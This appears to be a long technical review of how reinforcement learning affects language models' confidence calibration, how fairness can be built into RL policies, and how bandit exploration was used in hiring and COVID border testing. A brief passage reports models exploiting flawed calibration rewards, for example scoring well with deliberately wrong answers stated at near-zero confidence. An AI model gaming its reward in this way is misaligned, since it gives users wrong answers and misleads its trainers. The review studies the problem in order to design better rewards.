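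Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the two within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over bins

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and gets 45 right (75%), and gives 40 answers with a stated confidence of 70% and gets 26 right (65%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

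A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, like the lender who gives every applicant the average repayment rate. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so adding ten points to every confidence would leave it unchanged.

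### When confident wording scores higher

If the reward model used in RLHF gives confident wording a higher score, the language model learns to sound confident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confidence by adding a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the original dataset marked the answer as worse. On a common-sense quiz, language models also stated high confidence more often after being trained on human preferences than before.

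This is good evidence that the reward models are biased, but it does not show where the bias came from. The experiment did not involve human raters, who may prefer confident answers. Preference datasets also seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the added numbers were unlike most of the text the reward models were trained on.

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answers and low confidence on the worse ones. With Llama3-8B, a small open model, this cut the ECE on school maths problems by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy adjusts each reward during training:

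adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

r is the answer's score with the stated confidence removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, an answer one point above the average gains 0.8, and an answer one point below it loses the same amount. Both remedies count a preferred answer as correct, so they would still reward a model for confidently stating a popular falsehood.

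RLHF can also distort token probabilities. After preference collapse, a model's token probabilities and the agreement between its samples both make it look nearly certain, even where raters were split.

### When the reward records only right or wrong

For maths and coding problems, developers can check answers automatically and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is the same whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence, so it doesn't correct overconfidence. It also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

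This kind of training also raises token probabilities. Suppose a model can narrow each question down to two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. As with the 70/30 split among users, always choosing the first answer gives a higher average reward (0.6) than choosing each answer in proportion to how often it is right (0.52). Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer a probability of 100%, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

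Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. If two answers to a question appear in the examples in a 60/40 ratio, the model does best by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, say this is why supervised training tends to produce calibrated probabilities and reinforcement learning does not.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. As training progressed, they tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a competition for US school students. Average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and a version of ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

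### Rewarding accurate confidence

A scoring rule gives a model a reason to state its confidence accurately. The commonest is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

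The expected squared error is smallest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, and states a confidence. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error:

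| Outcome | Model states 60% | Model states 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | −0.36 | −1.00 |
| Average, if the chance of being right is 60% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

When the model's confidence is accurate, its average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the squared error alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score a perfect 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. Some combined rewards have the same flaw. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, the honest answer averages about −0.07 even with the reward for correctness, so a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero still scores higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions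 in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem and found that models exploit the flawed ones on some questions in practical datasets. A squared penalty avoids the problem only if its weight is no greater than the reward for a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer with certainty. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

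| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 points, only slightly better than the second model. The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

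*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied scoring rules to an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent states its chance of completing the task. Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

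Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated declining as better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one. Simply giving it an intermediate reward could produce a model that always declined, so they changed the training objective to keep encouraging the model to solve problems. On AIME, their most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

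### Why studies disagree

Training on right-or-wrong rewards seems to have mixed effects on calibration. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other tests.

The difference comes from accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the trained model's ECE matched its error rate on both tests (37% and 46%). Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it did not indicate which answers were right. If the untrained model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 93% on both tests, and training raised it by about 7 points on each. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA but by less than 1 point on the other test. ECE can fall because a model gets more answers right, even as its stated confidence becomes less informative. Ma and colleagues use their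 narrower measure of overconfidence for this reason.

Token probabilities from the same trained model had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, which is almost as bad, but an AUROC of 0.72. The probabilities were far too high, but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

This helps to explain why *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems in different ways and measured confidence from token probabilities. Before the model began reasoning, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32 after reinforcement learning, which is worse than random, and 0.53 after supervised training. After reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model had the higher AUROC. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of many sampled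 solutions raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so a model that does well on them could still be severely overconfident. Two of the four problem sets also contain only 30 questions each.

Results also differ on whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored 72.7% on maths, compared with 72.9% for right-or-wrong rewards. In Ma and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, RLCR was less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues prove that, for an overconfident model, a training step that improves accuracy can worsen calibration, because making right answers more probable also raises confidence. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible final policy, not the steps towards it, so both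 proofs can be correct.

Ma and colleagues' solution applies one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the tokens that state the confidence. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B.

### Comparing models before and after training

Commercial models go through several kinds of training, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning hard to isolate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with versions their developers had later trained to follow instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the later versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.1 points higher. Putting the questions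 in chat format added another 2.7 points. The later versions had received supervised training as well as training on preferences or rewards, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of the increase.

The researchers also found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher in the model's part by 16 points when the researchers measured it from token probabilities, 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. The test covered all four options for each question, so many of the answers presented as the model's own were not ones it would have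 chosen.

Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method more directly by training copies of Qwen3-4B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, on identical data from seven tasks. Supervised training cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Further reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable, as did direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Supervised training had an advantage because the data included examples of judging whether an answer was correct and the tests used the same seven tasks.

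Studies of finished commercial models have had mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Models trained to reason gave more nuanced estimates. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported low uncertainty. Neither study shows how reinforcement learning affected the models.

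Developers publish little that would settle the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though an earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. Their check was meant as an illustration, and it doesn't show what developers report about the newest models because it predates Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview treats calibration as part of honesty and includes tests of how often the model invents facts. That rate measures calibration only if it is compared with the model's confidence.

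### Languages, dialects and groups of users

The same confidence level can be much further from the truth for one group than for another, as with the lender's 70% forecasts. Reinforcement learning that pushes all confidence towards 100% could widen the calibration gap between groups even if accuracy stays the same. This harm is inferred from the mechanism.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements by language. They tested 25 models that give a probability to each of several fixed options. Companies can use such models to route requests or block harmful ones. On matched questions in 13 languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, which is twice the error rate.

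Setting a separate threshold for each language, using 500 labelled examples, brought accuracy back to about 95%. But the models were worse at ranking their Tamil answers, so at that accuracy they could accept only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Tamil speakers would get equally reliable automatic decisions, but a human or another system would have to handle far more of their requests.

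The true gaps may be larger. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on questions translated or written by people, but by only 0.6 on those translated by a language model. Part of that difference came from the choice of tasks and languages, but models also did better on machine translations than on human translations of the same questions. A developer who uses a language model to translate an English test could therefore miss much of the gap.

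Du and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and supervised training can also cause miscalibration across languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found, on two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages, that supervised training on widely used languages raised models' confidence in less-used ones with little or no gain in accuracy. Xie and colleagues argue for supervised training on the assumption that the training examples represent the questions the model will face, which was not true here.

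Confident wording can mislead users in any language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15% of strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, an older model, were wrong.

There is very little evidence on dialects and groups of users. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) raises differences in confidence by race, gender and age as an ethical concern, but this reveals little about whether confidence matches accuracy for the people using a model. The dialect studies in the previous section tested reward models' scores and choices, not language models' confidence in their answers. A direct test would put the same questions to a model in two dialects, before and after reinforcement learning, and compare how much ECE changed in each.

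## How can fairness be built into training, and what does it cost?

Developers can limit the gap between groups during training, give extra weight to whoever is worse off, or change the data before training starts. In most published tests, this reduced the reward by between almost nothing and a seventh. The harder problem is that developers usually measure fairness with the same biased or sparse records they use to train the policy, so a policy can stay within its fairness limit in the data but exceed it in use.

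### A limit on the gap between groups

Guo and colleagues enforced their limit on the gap between men's and women's prescription pickup rates with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that acts as a price on exceeding the limit. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

V(π) − λ × (F(π) − ε)

where V(π) is again the average reward, F(π) the gap and ε the tolerance. After each change to the policy, training also updates the price:

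λ ← λ + s × (F(π) − ε), but never below 0

Here s is a step size that the developer chooses. While women are ahead, the policy update multiplies women's rewards by 1 − λ and men's by 1 + λ.

Suppose λ starts at 0, s is 5 and the tolerance is 4 percentage points. The unconstrained policy's gap of 7 points (80% for women, 73% for men) exceeds the tolerance by 3 points, or 0.03, so λ rises to 0.15. The next update weights women's rewards by 0.85 and men's by 1.15. If there are equal numbers of women and men, a change that gains men 3 points and loses women 4 now counts as a slight improvement (3.45 against 3.40). If the gap falls to 5 points, λ still rises, to 0.20. It falls only when the gap is below 4 points.

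If λ exceeds 1, the weight on women's rewards turns negative, and training lowers their pickup rate. Guo and colleagues warn against this. Capping λ below 1 prevents it, but then training may never reach the limit.

A simpler method sets the penalty for unfairness in advance. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) penalised both the gap in rewards so far and the gap in expected future rewards. They tested this in a simulated harvesting game in which some players move more slowly. The gap shrank on all three of their fairness measures, but rewards also fell, by similar proportions for slow and fast players. A fixed penalty is easy to add, but it doesn't limit the gap to a chosen size.

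Designers also have to decide what the limit covers. A limit on long-run return lets a group lose early and catch up later. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* rules this out by requiring equal treatment at every step. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the gap between groups in each task, so an advantage in one task cannot make up for a disadvantage in another.

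### Why exact fairness can take exponentially long

Jabbari and colleagues set a much stricter rule, which applies to every choice the learner makes, including those it makes while still learning. With high probability, it must satisfy

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then Pr(a) ≥ Pr(a′)

where Q* is an action's true long-term return and Pr is the probability that the learner chooses it. Two equally good actions must therefore have equal probabilities. Until the learner has evidence that one action is better, it has to choose between them at random.

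An example is a row of 20 states in which one action moves the learner a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the learner reaches the last state, it has no evidence about whether going forward is better, so the fairness rule requires it to choose each action half the time. Reaching the last state takes 19 forward moves in a row, which happens after about a million steps on average. A learner without the rule could get there in 19 steps. Each extra state roughly doubles the average time, and with k actions, only one of which leads forward, the time grows like kⁿ for n states.

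Jabbari and colleagues considered two ways to relax the rule. One lets the probabilities differ slightly. If they can differ by 0.1, the learner can go forward 55% of the time and needs about 190,000 steps, but that number still grows exponentially with the length of the row.

The other relaxation lets the learner favour a worse action if its long-term return is within a set tolerance of the better one's. Far from the end of the row, discounting makes the possible prize almost worthless, so the two actions have nearly equal returns and the learner can always go forward. It has to mix its choices only near the end. With this relaxation, learning time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1 − γ). For two actions, the exponential factor is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that this dependence is essentially unavoidable, so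 the relaxation makes learning practical only when the learner gives little weight to distant rewards.

These are worst cases for a learner that must be fair from its first decision. They don't rule out a limit on a policy's averages, like Guo and colleagues'. The strict rule also protects people less than its burden on the learner suggests. It forbids favouring a worse option but doesn't require favouring a better one, so an employer could prefer group A when A's applicants are better and choose at random when B's are better.

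### More weight for the worse off

Welfare methods replace the average reward with a sum in which gains to worse-off groups count for more:

W(π) = u(J₁) + u(J₂) + …

u(J) = J^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log J when α = 1

J₁ and J₂ are the groups' returns. Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum, and 1 gives Nash welfare. As α grows, the result approaches the max-min rule. In training, each group's return is weighted by J^(−α). If two groups have returns of 8 and 2, an extra point for the worse-off group counts four times as much as one for the better-off group under Nash welfare, and 16 times as much at α = 2.

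The choice of objective can change which policy ranks highest. Nash welfare adds the logarithms of the returns, so it ranks policies by the product of the returns.

| Policy | Returns of the two groups | Sum | Product | Lower return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 and 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Maximising the sum selects A, Nash welfare selects B, and max-min selects C. Limiting the gap to 3 also selects B, whose total return is 1 point lower than A's.

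*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* points out that requiring equal returns for all groups can make every group worse off, but maximizing the lowest group's return (max-min) gives each group at least the highest return that all groups could receive equally.

As with MaxMin-RLHF, the result can depend on how designers put the groups' returns on a common scale. Nash welfare is less sensitive to this choice because doubling all of one group's returns doesn't change the ranking of policies. Adding a constant to a group's returns can still change the ranking, and the logarithm is undefined for negative returns.

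### FairDICE and its reproduction

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, applied welfare objectives to offline learning. Their method maximises

u(J₁) + u(J₂) + … − β × D

where D measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the records. Training sets a weight for each recorded step and then imitates the steps with the highest weights. The returns can belong to groups of people, but the main tests used several goals for one agent.

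In one test, an agent in a four-room maze could reach any of three goals, and the data came from 300 random runs. When trained to maximise total return, the agent favoured the nearest goal. Its total return was 0.086, and it scored 0.50 on an evenness index, which is 1 when all goals bring equal reward and 1/3 when only one brings any. Maximising Nash welfare instead raised evenness to 0.996 and lowered total return by about 5%, to 0.082.

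Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, reproduced the maze result after obtaining the original code, but the results on simulated robots did not hold up. A programming error had given every recorded step the same weight, so the published code was doing plain behavioural cloning. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error.

The error meant that β had no effect, which also explains why FairDICE had seemed to work equally well at almost any β. After Adema and colleagues corrected it, FairDICE did worse than plain cloning at most settings. With the best setting, it roughly matched cloning on most of the robot tasks and clearly beat it on one. Finding that setting required trial runs in the simulator, which a developer with only past records can't do.

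On biased data, in which 80% of visits went to one goal and 10% to each of the others, FairDICE was substantially fairer than the average-reward baseline, but its evenness peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 on balanced data. With a weak penalty for departing from the records, Nash welfare was also about 10 points lower. Because Nash welfare here is a sum of three logarithms, that drop is equivalent to dividing every return by about 28, so the policy probably almost never reached some goals in some runs.

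In a simulation with 100 people in five overlapping groups, FairDICE's performance again depended on the data. It came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when the records came from a policy that always favoured one group.

### Changing the data first

Preprocessing leaves the training objective alone and changes the records. Reweighting groups to their true shares is one example. Another aims at counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's chance of receiving each action would be the same if that person had belonged to a different group:

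Pr(action, given the person's actual history) = Pr(action, given the history the same person would have had in another group)

The comparison keeps past actions and the person's other characteristics fixed.

In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used PowerED, a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids, to develop a method for building fairness into training. Each week, a learned policy chose between a short recorded call, a longer one and a live call with a counsellor, based partly on patients' own pain reports. Some research suggests that Hispanic Americans report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so a policy could offer them fewer live calls even if ethnicity was not one of its inputs.

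Suppose patients in group A report an average pain level of 4 and patients in group B report an average of 6. A patient in A who reports 5 is one point above the group's average, so the method estimates that the same patient would have reported 7 in group B. It replaces the report with the pair (5, 7). A patient in B who reports 7 gets the same pair, so the policy treats the two alike. The method repeats this each week, using a model of how the previous state, the action and the group affect the next report. It also replaces each reward with an average over the groups.

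*PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) releases software for the method and tests it on synthetic records of 500 people over ten steps. Its unfairness score ranges from 0 (best) to 1.

| Training | Estimated return | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −1.444 | 0 |
| Group membership included | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Group membership removed | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Preprocessed data | 7.358 | 0.042 |

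Removing group membership did not help, because it still influenced the other variables. Preprocessing removed most of the unfairness but reduced the return by 14%. The remaining unfairness of 0.042 comes from errors in estimating how states change.

The result depends on causal assumptions. The records must contain everything that affected both past actions and their outcomes. This holds in PowerED, where a program chose the calls from recorded information, but it often fails in ordinary medical records. The next state must depend only on the current state, the action and the group. The method also assumes that each person's difference is added to the group's average, as in the example.

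*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that last assumption. Its method preserves a patient's rank within the group rather than their distance from the group's average. If reports in group B are twice as spread out, a patient who reports 5 in A might correspond to one who reports 8 in B. The method still assumes that a person would have the same rank in either group. No data can confirm this, because each patient is observed in only one group.

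The records also cannot show why the groups' reports differ. Treating 5 and 7 alike corrects an error if group A under-reports its pain, but it ignores a difference that matters for treatment if group A's members really are in less pain.

### Hiring and fraud detection with biased rewards

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, treat each fairness measure as a separate reward that is highest when the measured gap is zero. Their system learns a range of policies with different trade-offs for people to choose from. In one simulation, it hires a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In another, it decides which card payments to check for fraud while treating customers from two continents alike. Fairness between men and women reduced performance only slightly in hiring, but the trade-offs in fraud detection were larger.

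Cimpean and colleagues then biased the performance reward. In hiring, they added 0.1 to the reward for men, or only for Belgian men. In fraud detection, they added 0.1 for payments from one continent, or only for that continent's payments to one merchant. Because the system was also optimising fairness, its group fairness scores hardly changed. Performance rose slightly, though the added bonus may explain the rise.

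This is encouraging, but the bias affected only the performance reward. The system optimised equal hiring rates, which anyone can calculate from the decisions alone. Equal opportunity also depends on which rejected applicants were qualified. The simulator supplied that information, but an employer would not have it because of selective labels. Cimpean and colleagues suggest predicting it from earlier labelled data, which would often have the same gap. Their group measures also compared only men with women, so the results could not show whether the bonus for Belgian men hurt foreign men.

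### Fair in the records, unfair in use

Biased records can make an unequal policy appear to meet a fairness limit. In the earlier hospital example, treatment 1 improves a blood test in 75% of group B patients but cures only 40%. If the test accurately reflects group A's 80% cure rate, the recorded gap between the groups is 5 points, so treatment 1 would meet a 5-point limit even though the true gap is 40 points.

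Better statistical methods don't solve this problem. Guo and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which predicts each reward with a model and then corrects the predictions using importance weights. It works well if either the model or the weights are accurate, but both the model and the correction rely on the recorded outcomes being correct.

Sparse records cause a different error. Suppose a policy succeeds for half the people in each of two groups, and the data cover 1,000 people from one group and 25 from the other. The true gap is zero, but the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so its average absolute size would be about 8 points. Training would then raise λ and give up reward to correct noise.

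The opposite mistake, accepting an unfair policy because it looks fair, is harder to notice. Training searches many policies for one with a small estimated gap, and some look fair by chance, just as the action with the highest estimated value tends to be overrated. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests on drug-use data, the average gap was 0.058 even though the limit was 0.03.

If success rates are near 50% and the minority makes up 10% of the data, measuring the gap in success rates to within 5 percentage points takes about 430 minority records and 3,840 majority records. These records must also show what happened under the choices the policy would make, and off-policy evaluation often has far fewer such records.

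A developer can demand more certainty by limiting the upper end of the gap's confidence interval. RobinHood, the earlier algorithm in Guo and colleagues' comparison, does this. Whenever the upper end is above the limit, the algorithm works only to lower it, without regard to reward. This explains why it did worse than guessing on the drug-use data. Small groups have wide intervals, so this guarantee reduces performance most when data are scarce.

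### Missing labels and overlapping groups

Guo and colleagues' method, FAReL and PyCFRL all require each person's group. Many records don't include it, and guessing it makes the measured gap between groups too small. Suppose two groups are the same size and a model labels 80% of each group correctly, with errors unrelated to outcomes. One in five people in each labelled group then belongs to the other group, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. MaxMin-RLHF avoids labels by grouping raters according to their choices, but these groups may not match the ones a developer wants to protect.

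People also belong to several groups at once. A policy can meet separate fairness limits for sex and race while still excluding Black men, and the measure in Meta's advertising system allows this. A set of d yes-or-no traits has 2^d combinations, so ten traits give 1,024.

Guo and colleagues handle several groups by adjusting only the pair with the largest gap at each step. With three education groups and a limit of 0.07, this cut the largest gap from 0.102 to 0.055 but also lowered average reward from 0.515 to 0.488. Checking every pair would become slow with a thousand groups.

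*Intersectional Fairness* instead sets up a game between two algorithms. One searches for the group that falls furthest short of a minimum return and raises the weight on that group's rewards. The other retrains the policy with the new weights. The search doesn't have to list every group when groups are defined by combinations of traits.

The basic guarantee applies to an average over several policies. It could be satisfied by tossing a coin between a policy that serves only group 1 and one that serves only group 2, even though every run would neglect one of the groups. The paper's remedy is to penalise each policy's shortfalls without crediting its surpluses.

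An efficient search doesn't make up for too little data. If 10,000 people are spread over 1,024 combinations, each combination has about ten people on average, and an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The group that looks worst off may have been unlucky, but the algorithm would still shift reward towards it.

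## How can a policy act on what it does not know?

A policy with little evidence about some people can make some decisions partly to learn from the results, or it can defer those cases to a person. When researchers replayed one company's hiring records, an algorithm that explored in this way picked far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, and an estimated larger share of its picks would have been hired. Deferring can prevent mistakes, but the studies below don't follow the people whose cases a system defers.

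### Two ways to explore

Suppose a lender can make one loan at a time and has two types of applicant. Of 400 past borrowers of the first type, 240 repaid (60%). Of 24 borrowers of the second type, 12 repaid (50%). A lender that always chooses the type with the higher estimated repayment rate would stop lending to the second type, although that type's true rate could plausibly be 65%.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

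score = estimate + 1.96 × standard error

The lender picks the type with the highest score, observes the result, updates that type's estimate and standard error, and repeats. The first type scores 60 + 5 = 65% and the second 50 + 20 = 70%, so the lender tries the second. (A pessimistic lender would subtract the same amounts.) If half of the new borrowers also repay, the second type's score drops below the first's after about 20 loans, and the lender switches back.

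Thompson sampling uses random draws instead. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each type's true repayment rate, such as a beta distribution based on the counts of repaid and defaulted loans. Before each loan, it draws one possible rate from each distribution and lends to the type with the higher draw. It then updates that type's distribution with the result. Here the second type would have the higher draw about one time in six at first, and about one time in ten after 20 more loans with half repaid.

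UCB treats identical applicants alike until its next update, whereas Thompson sampling can approve one and refuse the other on the same day.

### Choosing whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested UCB on 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a large US company. The company's recruiters reject 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of interviews lead to a hire. The algorithms learned from applications made in 2016 and 2017, then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019.

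A supervised-learning algorithm ranked applicants by the estimated chance that the company would hire them if it interviewed them. UCB started with the same estimate and added a bonus:

bonus = 1.96 × √((x − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − m))

Here x lists an applicant's characteristics, m is the average applicant, and V measures how much each characteristic varies in the training data. Unusual applicants get larger bonuses. If the only characteristic were one that 5% of people have, those people would get a bonus 19 times everyone else's. With many characteristics, including degrees and work history, Black and Hispanic applicants' bonuses were only slightly larger on average.

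| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% (actual) |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |
| UCB without race, ethnicity or gender | 14.1% | slightly below 27% |
| Supervised learning with racial quotas | 18.6% | about 10% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The quota performed badly, probably because it had to fill its places on a fixed schedule whether or not strong candidates had applied that week.

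The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates because nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues addressed this in three ways. They first looked only at people who got interviews, and compared UCB with a model trained to imitate the recruiters. The company hired 17% of those whom only UCB ranked in its top half, and 6% of those whom only the imitation model ranked in its top half.

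The table's results come from a second method, importance weighting, which fails if recruiters noticed something missing from the data. But the recruiters never met applicants, and the company assigned applicants to them at random. If recruiters could spot unrecorded strengths, the strictest ones should have had the best hiring rates, but they did not.

The third method uses the same random assignment to study people who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The 2.2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of roughly 3 points, so it adds little support.

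A bigger limitation is that the algorithms could learn only from interviews that had taken place. If UCB chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, only those five results entered the training data. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the test period. The results therefore show how the bonus changes who gets chosen, but provide little evidence about the value of what a company would learn. In a simulation where Black applicants steadily became stronger, UCB detected the change much sooner than supervised learning. When the simulated quality of minority applicants fell, UCB sharply cut the number it chose, so, unlike a quota, it doesn't guarantee representation.

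### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In summer 2020, Greece used a bandit system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) reports that Eva ran at all 40 entry points from 6 August to 1 November. At the peak, about 42,000 households a day submitted forms, and Greece tested about 17% of arriving households.

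Eva had little data to learn from. Only one or two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, and Eva used only the last 14 days of results because infection rates changed quickly. Travellers came from more than 17,000 regions, according to Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. Eva therefore grouped them into a smaller number of types and used empirical Bayes, which pulls estimates based on few tests towards the overall average. Suppose the average is 2 positives per 1,000 and counts as much as 1,000 tests. A type with one positive in ten tests then gets an estimate of (2 + 1)/(1,000 + 10), or 0.3%, instead of 10%.

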